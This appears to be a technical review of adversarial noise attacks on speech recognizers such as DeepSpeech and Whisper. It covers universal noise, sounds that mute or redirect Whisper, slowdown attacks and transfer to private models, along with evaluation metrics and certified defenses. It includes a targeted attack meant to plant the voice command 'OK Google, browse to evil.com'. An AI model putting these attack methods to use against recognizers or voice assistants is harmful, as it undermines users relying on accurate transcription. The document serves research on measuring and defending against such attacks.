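At a bound of 300, the noise was about as loud as the average noise in Carlini and Wagner's attack. It succeeded on 89.5% of the training recordings and 89.1% of the test recordings, so it worked almost equally well on speech it had not been trained on. Random noise with the same bound succeeded far less often on DeepSpeech.

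The paper is inconsistent in places. In the comparison with random noise, the text gives the universal noise a success rate of 65% at a bound of 100, but the results table gives 56% for test recordings and 57% for training recordings. The text also says that 1,000 training recordings are enough for a success rate of 80.47%, which is the table's figure for a bound of 200, so it is unclear whether the table is based on 1,000 training recordings or 5,000.

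The noise may also be more noticeable than the decibel figures suggest, because they compare only the loudest sample of the noise with the loudest sample of the speech. Speech rarely reaches its peak, but an attack that moves every sample by a fixed step tends to push much of the noise to its limit. Neekhara and colleagues call the noise "quasi-imperceptible" but report no listening test.

The noise transferred far better than the attacks in the 2020 review by Abdullah and colleagues, probably in large part because the review counted an attack as successful only if it produced a chosen sentence. Noise that has to work on thousands of recordings may also depend less on the quirks of one model. However, Neekhara and colleagues give no random-noise result for WaveNet, so some of the 63% could be due to WaveNet performing badly with any noise.

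### What the success rate hides

Suppose an attack produces a CER of 100% on half of the recordings and leaves the other half untouched. The mean CER and the success rate are both 50%. If another attack gives every recording a CER of 45%, the mean is nearly the same but the success rate is zero. A slight increase in the noise that raises every recording's CER to 55% would then raise the success rate to 100%.

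More generally, every success adds at least $t$ to the sum of the error rates, so if the mean CER is $m$, the success rate is at most $m/t$. If no recording has a CER above 100%, the success rate is also at least $(m-t)/(1-t)$. For WaveNet at a bound of 400, the mean was 60%, so the success rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 100%, and the measured rate was 63%.

Having both figures tells a reader more than either one alone. On DeepSpeech at a bound of 300, 11% of the test recordings failed the criterion. Each had a CER of at most 50%, so together they added at most 5.5 points to the mean of 111%. The successful recordings must therefore have had an average CER of at least 118%, far above the threshold. (Some of the transcripts must also have become longer than the clean ones, because a CER above 100% is impossible otherwise.)

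This is a little surprising, since the program stops working on a recording as soon as it passes 50%. It probably happens because all recordings share the noise, so whatever the program adds for one also damages the others. If an attack makes separate noise for each recording and stops at the threshold, most of the error rates could end up just above it. A slightly higher threshold might then reduce a 90% success rate to almost nothing.

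The success rate and the mean CER can move in opposite directions. On the training recordings, raising the bound from 300 to 400 increased the success rate from 89.5% to 90.6% but lowered the mean CER from 110% to 106%. On WaveNet, the same change raised the success rate by 21 points and the mean CER by 13. WaveNet's mean CER was already 47% at 300, and many transcripts may have been just short of the 50% threshold, so someone who saw only the success rates might wrongly conclude that the noise suddenly began to work at 400.

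### Error rates and meaning

The aim was to make the original text impossible to recover, and an edit distance can only approximate that. If someone says "we are going to go" and the recognizer writes "we're gonna go", most of the words differ but the meaning is the same. In an example from Khare and colleagues' attack, "the one you are blocking" became "the money of locking". *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical conversations, gives an example in which "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding", which reverses the meaning.

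| Correct text | Transcript | WER | CER | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we are going to go | we're gonna go | 80% | 39% | same |
| the one you are blocking | the money of locking | 80% | 33% | lost |
| there is some extra bleeding | there isn't some extra bleeding | 20% | 11% | reversed |

None of these transcripts would count as a success with a CER threshold of 50%, but the first two would with a WER threshold of 50%. No threshold on either measure can accept the second and third transcripts and reject the first, because the first, which is harmless, has the highest CER and ties for the highest WER. The third, which reverses the meaning, has the lowest error rates, as "turn on" for "turn off" did in the kitchen-light example.

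These cases are hand-picked, but there is also systematic evidence, some of which supports counting characters instead of words. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026), 119 people compared pairs of machine transcripts with the correct text and chose the one that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand. The 1,000 comparisons all came from audiobooks. The annotators were unanimous on 48% of them, and in those cases they preferred the transcript with the lower CER 86% of the time and the one with the lower WER 75% of the time. The best measure that uses a language model to compare meanings was not significantly better than CER.

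WER may have done worse partly because of ties, since two transcripts of the same sentence have the same WER if each has one wrong word. A more important limitation is that the four recognizers had WERs of only 3% to 8%, and choosing the better of two good transcripts is a different task from deciding whether a badly damaged one is still understandable.

Ellis and colleagues studied transcripts closer to what an attack produces, with an average WER of about 50%. Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with their machine transcripts. For each, they decided whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition, and if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. Ellis and colleagues then measured how well the error rates matched these labels using Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they fully agree. It was 0.21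 for WER and 0.23 for CER. Transcripts with a significant impact had an average WER only 15 points higher than harmless ones, and an average CER only 6 points higher.

In one case, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swelling or their throat was closing up. The patient's answer began "Not throat", which the recognizer transcribed as "not so". The WER for the whole answer was 11.8%, and the clinicians rated the impact as significant. In another, a patient who was asked about nausea said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". The WER was 33.3%, and the clinicians saw no change in meaning. Any WER threshold low enough to flag the first error would also flag the second.

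These correlations probably understate how well error rates track meaning in general, because the clinicians judged medical importance. Under their instructions, a garbled remark about an address counted as harmless even if nobody could understand it. The labels are also somewhat subjective, as the two clinicians initially agreed on 79% of them.

Averages over many recordings seem to track meaning better than individual error rates do. *WAXAL* (2026), which presents a collection of African-language speech, used a language model to score transcripts in 19 languages as preserving the meaning fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The average was 0.667, and languages with low WERs, such as Shona, also had the highest scores for meaning. A mean error rate may therefore be a reasonable way to compare two attacks. An adversarial criterion has to judge single recordings, which is harder because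 one recording's error rate is weak evidence that the attack destroyed its meaning.

One could replace the threshold with a direct judgment of meaning. *Assessing ASR performance with meaning preservation* (Tomanek and Martín, Google, 2024) describes a language model tuned to make such judgments for speech from people with speech impairments. WERs for these speakers often exceed 20% and can exceed 60%, but a transcript can still be useful if it conveys what the person meant. People labeled 4,731 pairs of correct and machine-made transcripts according to whether the meaning was preserved. On held-out test data, the model reached an area under the curve of 0.9, which means that, given one transcript that preserves the meaning and one that does not, it scores the first higher about 90% of the time. A much smaller model reached 0.88. The language model that Ellis and colleagues tuned to imitate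 their clinicians matched the agreed label in 90% of 50 test cases.

Under a criterion like this, "isn't some extra bleeding" would count as a successful attack, but "we're gonna go" would not. The criterion would also be less predictable than an edit distance. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses yes-or-no judgments of whether a transcript preserves the speaker's intent, and combines several rounds with the order swapped to make the verdicts more stable. The search for a universal noise checks its criterion repeatedly on thousands of recordings, which is fast with an edit distance but slow with a large language model. A practical compromise would be to search with the CER and use the language model only to score the final transcripts.

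### When one wrong word is enough

The loosest rule counts any WER above zero as success. It makes most sense when the defender is the one adding the noise. Many websites offer an audio CAPTCHA, in which visitors prove they are human by typing the words they hear. Programs can pass these tests with a speech recognizer. Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, propose adding adversarial noise to the recordings so that recognizers get them wrong and people still get them right. In their test a visitor has to type the sentence exactly, so one wrong word keeps a program out. A CER threshold of 50% would be far too strict here, because it would count many programs that failed the CAPTCHA as having passed.

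Hossen and Hei used 500 audiobook recordings of 6 to 12 words and generated the noise to attack DeepSpeech. With a single gradient step at the lowest noise setting, 94.8% of the transcripts had at least one error, though the mean WER was only 55.7%. With 50 steps and a higher noise limit, every transcript had at least one error and the mean WER was 112%.

They then played the 50-step recordings to other recognizers. Google's commercial service got 82.4% of them wrong, with a mean WER of 34.75%, or roughly three words in a nine-word sentence. But these errors are counted against the true text, and Google's service already got 38.4% of the clean recordings wrong (DeepSpeech got 34% wrong). A more useful comparison is the share that Google transcribed perfectly, which fell from 61.6% to 17.6%.

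An online test applied the same standard to 100 people, who typed 85% of the clean recordings perfectly and 74% of those with this noise. Long sentences seemed harder. With noise, people got 78% of the six-word recordings right and 58% of the twelve-word ones, though each figure comes from at most 32 answers. Allowing one wrong word would help both the people and the programs.

The noise's 82.4% success rate also overstates its protection, because a program can try again. If each attempt has an independent 17.6% chance of passing, the program has a 62% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Its operator can improve the odds by rounding the sound samples to coarser values, which removes some of the noise. This rounding raised Google's rate of perfect transcripts to 23.4%. When Hossen and Hei designed the noise to survive it, the rate was 18.4%.

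Outside CAPTCHAs, the rule is harder to justify, because an attack can succeed while leaving most of the transcript correct. *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2022) adopts the rule from the Kenansville study and applies it to an attack that changes or deletes sounds that louder ones already mask. In its tests on Common Voice, the Kenansville attack succeeded 54% of the time against Google's recognizer, but the mean WER was only 14%. The successful recordings therefore had about a quarter of their words wrong on average, and a 50% WER threshold would have cut the success rate to 28% at most.

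Their own deletion attack had a success rate of 80% and a mean WER of 38%. It was about one and a half times as effective as the Kenansville attack by success rate, but almost three times as effective by mean WER.

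## Whisper: empty transcripts, invented text and error rates above 100%

A mean word error rate (WER) can obscure both how many recordings an attack spoiled and what the recognizer output instead. This matters especially for OpenAI's Whisper because it generates text one token at a time, and the length of the speech only loosely constrains the length of the text. Certain noise can make it output nothing, a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, or the same word repeatedly, and any of these can have a WER of 100%.

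### Static and adversarial noise

Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech and is unusually robust to background noise. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj tested whether this robustness extends to attacks. They altered each of 75 audiobook clips over 200 gradient steps to maximize Whisper's training loss at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). For comparison, they added white noise as strong as the speech (an SNR of 0 decibels).

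| Model | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |
| SpeechBrain, trained on audiobooks only | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |

Adversarial noise at 40 decibels harmed the Whisper models at least as much as white noise with 10,000 times its energy. The SpeechBrain model, which is closest in size to Whisper small, had almost the same WER as that model under attack, though it did far worse in white noise. Whisper's huge training set apparently did not protect it from untargeted attacks.

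Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe 17 clips as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", counting only exact matches as successes. Between 9 and 17 attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The successes on the largest model had an average SNR of 26.6 decibels, so at least some of them fell below the paper's 30-decibel minimum.

### Five transcripts with the same error rate

| What the speaker says | What the recognizer writes | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | WER |
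|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn off the kitchen light | (nothing) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| turn off the kitchen light | thanks for watching | 3 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| turn off the kitchen light | turn off the kitchen light light light light light light | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| turn off the kitchen light | tur n off the kit chen lite | 3 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| éteins la lumière de la cuisine | turn off the kitchen light | 5 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

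An empty transcript is easy to notice, while "thanks for watching" gives no sign that anything went wrong. The transcript with the repeated "light" contains the whole command. Someone reading "tur n off the kit chen lite" aloud could probably recover the command too, and its character error rate (CER) is only 19%. The last row is a correct translation of the French. Reporting substitutions, deletions and insertions separately lets readers distinguish most of these cases, and it takes no extra work because calculating the WER already requires all three counts.

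Above 100%, the WER does reveal something about the errors. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed the number of words in the reference, $N$, so the number of insertions $I$ must satisfy

$$I \ge (\text{WER} - 1)\,N.$$

At a WER of 164%, for example, there are at least 64 insertions for every 100 reference words.

Because insertions have no upper limit, a single clip can dominate the average WER. Suppose an attack leaves 19 ten-word transcripts perfect, but on a twentieth the recognizer adds 200 extra words. That clip's WER is 2,000%, and the mean over all 20 is 100%. Capping each clip's WER at 100% brings the mean down to 5%, which describes the results much better. But the cap also scores ten wrong words and 200 extra ones the same, which would hide the whole effect of an attack designed to lengthen the output. Reporting both averages seems best. The cap doesn't affect a success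 rate with a threshold below 100%, since it never moves a clip across the threshold.

### Silencing the transcript

Whisper stops writing when its decoder produces a special token that marks the end of the text. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that makes this the very first token. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, and the attacker puts it before the speech, not on top of it. If $a$ is the sound and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are training clips, the search maximizes

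$$\prod_j P(\text{first token} = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x_j)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two recordings end to end. A limit on amplitude keeps the sound quieter than typical speech. Like the first universal noise against DeepSpeech, it has to work on recordings that the attacker has never heard.

An attack meant to make Whisper return an empty transcript succeeds if the first token is the end marker. Raina and colleagues made one sound for each of eight versions of Whisper. On new audiobook clips, these sounds left between 97.8% and 99.7% of transcripts empty and cut the average transcript from about 18 words to less than one. A random sound of the same length had no such effect.

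A WER threshold would be a poor substitute here, because garbled text can also reach 100% and still reveal a name, which matters to someone trying to keep a conversation private. The average length of the output is more useful, especially for failed attacks. On the medium-sized model, the clips that the attack failed to silence were long. Their transcripts averaged 43 words before the attack and still averaged 25 words after it.

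### Switching the task

Whisper can also translate speech into English. A token at the start of the decoder's input selects transcription or translation, and an attacker who controls only the sound can't change it. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, played another sound before the speech, which could make Whisper translate even when the token selected transcription. They measured success by a language detector's estimate of the probability that the output was English.

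With French speech, a quiet 0.64-second sound gave an average probability of 43%, and a louder one of the same length gave 62%. A five-second sound reached 98%, but its amplitude was allowed to go up to 2.0, which is hardly a limit because Whisper normally takes samples between −1 and 1.

In this experiment, a lower WER means a more successful attack, because the reference is an English translation. The WER fell from 115% without the attack to 57.6% with the five-second sound, close to the 55.3% that Whisper gets when a user asks for a translation. If the reference were a French transcript, almost every word of the same output would be wrong.

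The attack either worked completely or did nothing. The detector gave each output a probability of being English that was close to 0% or close to 100%, so cutoffs of 20% and 80% would give almost the same success rate. Error rates rarely cluster at two extremes like this.

The output can be English without being a good translation. The five-second sound made for Russian speech gave an average probability of English of 95%, but the BLEU score was 10.4, compared with 14.6 in ordinary translation mode. In 167 clips the text began with "however, it is clear that", a phrase that opened only one translation without the attack. The language criterion counts all of these as successes, but counting insertions reveals the invented opening.

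Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper's language detector directly. The detector is an ordinary classifier, so the attack succeeds if the predicted language changes, as in image attacks. The effect on the transcript varied widely between languages. When the detector chose the wrong language, the WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which Whisper had seen little of in training, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of two languages. The damage was smaller for the languages with the most training data, such as Italian.

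### Wasting computation

Each token requires a pass through the decoder, so an attacker can slow down a recognizer by delaying the end marker. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) does this with noise that lowers the marker's probability at every position and, at the last one, favors the runner-up token. It measures the number of tokens and the time taken. It sets no threshold for success, though a natural one would require the output to become some number of times longer.

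The reported slowdown of up to 40 times comes from Speech2Text, an older encoder-decoder model, whose average output on audiobook clips grew from 22 tokens to the maximum of 1,001. Whisper slowed down much less, taking 60% to 69% longer as its output grew by 70% to 87%. CTC recognizers aren't vulnerable to this attack in the same way, because they produce a fixed number of symbols for a given length of sound.

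Haque and colleagues also tested random noise of roughly similar strength. It usually left the length of Speech2Text's output nearly unchanged, but on one collection of recordings the average length rose by 46%, and at least one clip produced 1,001 tokens, so ordinary noise can evidently cause runaway transcripts too. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) applies the idea of forcing long outputs to language models that respond to speech, where endless output keeps other people from using a shared server.

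### Noise from a public model against private versions

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* gave early evidence that private versions of public recognizers may be vulnerable. Noise made using one fine-tuned version of wav2vec 2.0 raised another version's WER to at least 80% at an SNR of 25 decibels. *TransferBreaker* studies an attacker who has only the public original.

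The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Whisper and two CTC models on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, which makes twelve private recognizers. They then made noise on the public originals with an SNR of at least 27 decibels, so that it had at most about 1/500 of the speech's energy. On the private recognizers it raised the average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. More fine-tuning hardly helped. After 1,000 hours of Polish speech, the WER under attack was still about 82%. (They ran no listening test. Automatic measures suggest that the speech stayed intelligible, with a faint hiss in the pauses.)

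The success criterion, a large rise in WER with no fixed cutoff, is good enough for the undefended recognizers, since even the smallest of the twelve increases was 59 percentage points. It is more awkward for the defended ones:

| Training | WER, clean | WER with noise from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

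Does a rise from 18.9% to 27.8% mean that the attack failed, or just that it got weaker? The criterion doesn't settle it.

Standard adversarial training makes new noise against the recognizer as it currently stands and teaches it to transcribe the noisy clips correctly. The researchers think this asks too much, because it tries to protect the recognizer from every direction when this attacker can only use the public model. Their own method minimizes

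$$\mathcal{L}(x) + 4\,\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training loss. The last term pulls the private encoder's output for a noisy clip, $h_t(x+\delta)$, toward the public encoder's output for the clean clip, $h_b(x)$, and $d$ is the number of values in that output. At each step a coin flip selects the noise $\delta$. Half the time it comes from the public model alone. Otherwise its gradient starts out mostly from the public model and shifts until the two models contribute equally.

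The mixed noise is meant to counter attackers who know about the defense. They can train a copy of the model with the same method on other recordings, then use it to generate their noise. On the Polish version of Whisper medium, the WER was 24.2% with noise from the public model and 44.1% with noise from a copy. It rose to 48.6% when the copy had the same training data, and to 57.5% with noise from the private model itself. The headline figure of 27.8% therefore applies only to attackers who don't try to imitate the defense. Averaged over Polish and Portuguese, the WER with noise from a copy was 43.1%, barely better than the 45.0% for standard adversarial training.

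### Insertions and fragments

The researchers attribute Whisper's high error rates mainly to insertions. Its decoder uses its own earlier output as input, so a bad start can make it repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. In their example, the speaker says in Portuguese that a train arrived ten minutes late, but Whisper outputs a message thanking the viewer for watching and crediting a subtitling community. That text looks like a leftover from subtitles in its training data.

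The reference has ten words and the invented text has seven, none of them shared, so the errors are seven substitutions, three deletions and no insertions. The WER is exactly 100%, the same as for an empty transcript.

CTC models don't use their earlier output as input, so their errors stay local. According to the researchers, most of these errors are substitutions and deletions, and WER exceeds 100% when the model splits words. In their Polish example, "zbiory byty obfite" becomes "z biory ble o bfte". Three words become five wrong ones, a WER of 167%, but correcting the text takes only 6 character edits against 18 characters in the original, a CER of 33%.

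The mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them consists of examples rather than counts, and average WER doesn't separate the two kinds of model well. The highest WER in the study, 171%, came from a public CTC model on Portuguese. By the inequality above, at least 71 of every 171 errors were insertions. Whisper's highest WER was 164%, so its minimum share of insertions is slightly smaller. CER separates the models better. Averaged over the three languages, it was 84% for the public Whisper models under attack and 67% for the CTC models, as one would expect if Whisper replaces the text and CTC models mangle it.

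The study leaves out targeted attacks. It argues that making speech unreadable is already enough to help someone evade moderation, keyword searches or compliance monitoring, and that requiring a specific output makes the attack harder. It also points out that a recognizer whose output always stays correct can't be made to write a chosen sentence. That is true, but with 27.8% of the words wrong on average, this argument doesn't rule out an attack that changes "off" to "on".

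### Sound rebuilt from altered features

Adversarial training works best against the kind of change used in training. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters a recording's internal features in WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, instead of adding noise. It shifts those features by up to 10% of their overall size, then rebuilds the recording with a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound. Over 50 steps, the attack pushes Whisper small away from the correct text while penalizing jitter and excess high frequencies.

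They compared it with other attacks, including the silencing sound, on audiobook clips. The defended recognizers are four versions of Whisper small with different kinds of adversarial training.

| Attack | WER, plain Whisper small | WER, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| Silencing sound | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% |
| *SlothSpeech* | 39.5% | 8.7–9.4% |
| Altered features | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

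The silencing sound looks like by far the strongest attack on the plain model, but it does almost nothing to the defended ones. This may be because the attack depends only on which token the model outputs first, and a little training is enough to change that. However, Liao and colleagues made every attack on the plain model and then replayed it on the defended ones, so their results don't rule out a different sound that would silence a defended model.

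An attack should be judged by a measure that fits its aim, as the *SlothSpeech* row shows. Its WER on the plain model is the lowest of the attacks here, but it is designed to make transcripts long rather than wrong, and Liao and colleagues tuned its settings for WER.

The altered recordings also raised the WER of two CTC recognizers to about 40%. Ten volunteers transcribed them with a WER of 5.5%, so the speech was still clear to people.

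### The noise level and the ordinary-noise baseline

A WER under attack means little without the noise level. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* plots the WER of several attacks against the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In one of its transfer tests, an attack gave a WER of 29% at an SNR of 30 decibels and 82% at 20 decibels, where the noise was louder relative to the speech.

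Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025), in *Decoding Deception*, run a black-box attack on Whisper using only its transcripts. They nudge individual input values up and down to estimate which changes make the transcript less similar to the correct one. They count an attack as successful once the WER reaches 50% and, with no strict limit on the noise, report a success rate of 100%.

However, the SNR was only 1.5 to 4 decibels, which means the noise had 71% to 40% as much energy as the speech. Static that loud might have caused the errors without any attack. In Olivier and Raj's tests, white noise at 0 decibels, which is somewhat louder, gave WERs of 93% for Whisper tiny and 52% for Whisper small. Aravindhan G and colleagues give no error rate for ordinary noise at their level, so readers cannot tell how much their search contributed.

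Their abstract gives an SNR of 35 decibels, but that figure belongs to a different attack, a single gradient step with full access to the model. At that level, it raised the WER of Whisper tiny from 5.60% to 5.66%. Olivier and Raj's 200-step attack raised the WER of a model of the same size to 103%, also at 35 decibels. The single-step attack changed the spectrogram instead of the sound, so the two decibel figures may not be strictly comparable. A low WER after an attack therefore doesn't show that the recognizer is robust, since the attack may have been weak.

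What a reader needs is the difference

$$\text{WER}(r,\, f(x+\delta)) - \text{WER}(r,\, f(x+n))$$

where $r$ is the true text and $n$ is ordinary noise at the same SNR as the adversarial noise $\delta$. Subtracting only the clean WER, as many papers do, credits the attacker with damage that any noise would have caused. Prescott and colleagues made the fairer comparison for a small Whisper model by also testing random noise of the same size.

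*TransferBreaker* compares its adversarial noise with a louder baseline, which is a stricter test than a baseline at the same level. On the fine-tuned Polish version of Whisper medium, a babble of voices at 15 decibels raised the WER from 9.6% to 12.9%. The adversarial noise raised the WER to 86.7% with about a sixteenth of the babble's energy.

An SNR makes little sense for the altered features, because the vocoder rebuilds the whole waveform. Liao and colleagues ran the equivalent control, which is the same process without the part that attacks the recognizer. It gave a WER of 6.6%, against 75.4% for the full attack. When they played recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with phones, the WER was 7.5% for untouched speech and 78.2% for attacked speech.

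## A provable guarantee built on a word error rate threshold

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change a model's output, whatever method the attacker uses. This makes it stronger evidence of robustness than a low word error rate (WER) under attack. Certificates for large image classifiers usually come from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among classes. Voting doesn't work for whole transcripts, because they almost never repeat. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj avoid this problem by checking only whether a transcript's WER is below a threshold. Their proof is valid, but it covers only noise far quieter than attackers use.

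### Smoothing a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier. They make many copies of an image and add independent Gaussian noise to each, shifting every pixel by a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. A small perturbation to the image barely changes the overall collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the label counts much.

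If the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the prediction. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared values. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$. The formula assumes nothing about the network, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius is possible if $p$ is all one knows. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was provably correct on about 49% of images for any perturbation of length up to 0.5, enough to change a single pixel by half its range.

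The method works because a classifier has a limited number of classes, but the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with the length of the speech. Olivier and Raj report that with noise 15 decibels below the speech, 100 runs of even their most stable recognizers typically gave 100 different transcripts. Finding the most likely transcript with any confidence would take thousands of runs.

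### A yes-or-no question about the transcript

They solve this by fixing a sentence $s$ and a threshold $k$, then checking whether each noisy run's transcript has a WER below $k$ against $s$. The recognizer and this check together form a binary classifier that outputs "yes" or "no". The check is the opposite of the untargeted criterion with $s$ as the reference and $k$ as the threshold, so the attacker wants a "no".

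Let $f$ be the recognizer and $\eta$ the smoothing noise. The proposition is that if

$$P\big[\text{WER}(s,\, f(x+\eta)) < k\big] \ge p > \tfrac12,$$

then for every perturbation $\delta$ shorter than $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$,

$$P\big[\text{WER}(s,\, f(x+\delta+\eta)) < k\big] > \tfrac12.$$

Olivier and Raj derive this directly from the theorem for classifiers. Written out in full, the proof goes as follows.

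1. Let $A$ be the set of all recordings for which the answer is yes. Its shape is unknown, but noisy copies of $x$ land in it with probability at least $p$. The task is to find out how far this probability can fall when the copies are centered on $x+\delta$ instead.

2. For any recording $z$, divide its probability density after the shift by its density before. For Gaussian noise the ratio is
$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$
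which grows as $z$ moves away from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$.

3. The worst case for the defender is a set made up of the recordings with the lowest ratios. That is a half-space $H$, everything on one side of a flat boundary, where $\delta\cdot(z-x) \le c$. Choose $c$ so that $H$ has probability exactly $p$ before the shift. Any other $A$ with probability at least $p$ has at least as much probability outside $H$ as it lacks inside $H$. Ratios are higher outside $H$, so after the shift $A$ is still at least as probable as $H$.

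4. Before the shift, $\delta\cdot(z-x)$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\delta\rVert$, so $c = \sigma\lVert\delta\rVert\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The shift moves the mean to $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ and leaves the spread alone. The probability of $H$ is then
$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

5. This is above one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the claim.

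The proof doesn't depend on how the WER works. The question could be based on the character error rate, or on a language model's output on whether the meaning was preserved, and the radius would follow from $p$ in the same way.

The sentence $s$ need not be correct either. Olivier and Raj use the recognizer's own transcript as $s$, so the certificate shows only that the output is stable.

### How much noise the guarantee covers

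With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.026. Take ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05. The length of this recording, measured in the same way, is $0.05\times\sqrt{160{,}000} = 20$. The certified noise therefore has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of

$$20\log_{10}\frac{20}{0.0256} \approx 58 \text{ decibels}.$$

Carlini and Wagner's attack broke the undefended recognizer with noise at 27 decibels, which has about 35 times the amplitude.

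The smoothing noise in this example is at 8 decibels, so it is 50 decibels louder than anything the certificate covers. The reason is that random noise spreads over all 160,000 samples, whereas an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the single worst direction. In any one direction the random noise has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$, and it can't hide a shift much larger than that. (One passage in the paper gives $\sigma$ as 0.1 and 0.2, but the decibel values beside it fit the 0.01 and 0.02 in the tables.)

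Louder smoothing noise doesn't solve this, because certifying noise at 27 decibels with the same $p$ would take a $\sigma$ of about 0.7, which would make the smoothing noise 23 decibels louder than the speech. Raising $p$ has a limit too, because $p$ must be estimated from a finite number of runs. If all 10,000 runs return yes, one can claim with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.9993. This gives $R = 3.2\sigma$, or 50 decibels in the example.

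Certificates that researchers have actually computed for sound are no better. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, smoothed classifiers of spoken keywords and environmental sounds. Depending on $\sigma$, the median certified noise was 66 to 84 decibels below the signal for the keywords and 73 to 91 for the environmental sounds. These figures are higher than in the example partly because the smoothing noise was much quieter, at least 34 decibels below the signal. The median radius was 3.2$\sigma$ on both collections, the largest that their 10,000 runs could certify. The figures for environmental sounds are 7 decibels higher only because those clips last five seconds instead of one, since both collections had the same average loudness.

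### Choosing the threshold

A larger $k$ makes more runs answer yes, which raises $p$ and the certified radius, but it also allows more damage. Suppose the ten-second clip contains 20 words, and that noisy runs with $\sigma = 0.02$ make errors at these rates:

| Errors allowed in 20 words | Runs within the limit | Certified radius | SNR of certified noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5%) | 40% | none | – |
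| 2 (10%) | 60% | 0.005 | 72 dB |
| 4 (20%) | 90% | 0.026 | 58 dB |
| 6 (30%) | 99% | 0.047 | 53 dB |

Allowing one error gives no certificate, because fewer than half of the runs qualify. Allowing six gives the best radius, but a guarantee that up to 30% of the words may be wrong is of little use to someone dictating a prescription. Every row also allows the single error that turns "off" into "on". Ruling that out brings back the original problem, because $k$ must be low enough to accept only perfect matches, and more than half of the noisy runs would then have to reproduce $s$ exactly.

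The certificate is more useful against targeted attacks. If the attacker's target sentence has a WER of $k$ or more against $s$, fewer than half of the runs can produce it under any perturbation within the radius. "Transfer money to my account" shares hardly any words with most sentences, so it usually meets this condition even when $k$ is high.

### The defense that Olivier and Raj tested

Olivier and Raj never computed a certificate. They estimated that computing one would take tens of thousands of runs per sentence, too many for their single graphics card. Instead, they tested a practical defense that adds noise to the recording 16 times, transcribes each copy and combines the transcripts by voting on words.

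The voting method is Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction (ROVER), which the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the outputs of different recognizers. It takes one transcript as a base and aligns the others to it one at a time, using word timings and a procedure close to edit distance. Each position then has a list of candidates, which can be words or silence, and ROVER picks the most frequent one. Suppose three runs give "turn of the kitchen light", "turn off a kitchen light" and "turn off the chicken light". All three are wrong and no two match, but voting word by word gives "turn off the kitchen light".

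On DeepSpeech 2 without special training, smoothing noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ raised the WER from 9.7% to 63%. Voting on whole sentences over 100 runs did not help, giving a WER of 69%, while ROVER with 16 runs lowered it to 50%. Training the recognizer on noisy speech helped far more, and combining this training with ROVER lowered the WER to 12%.

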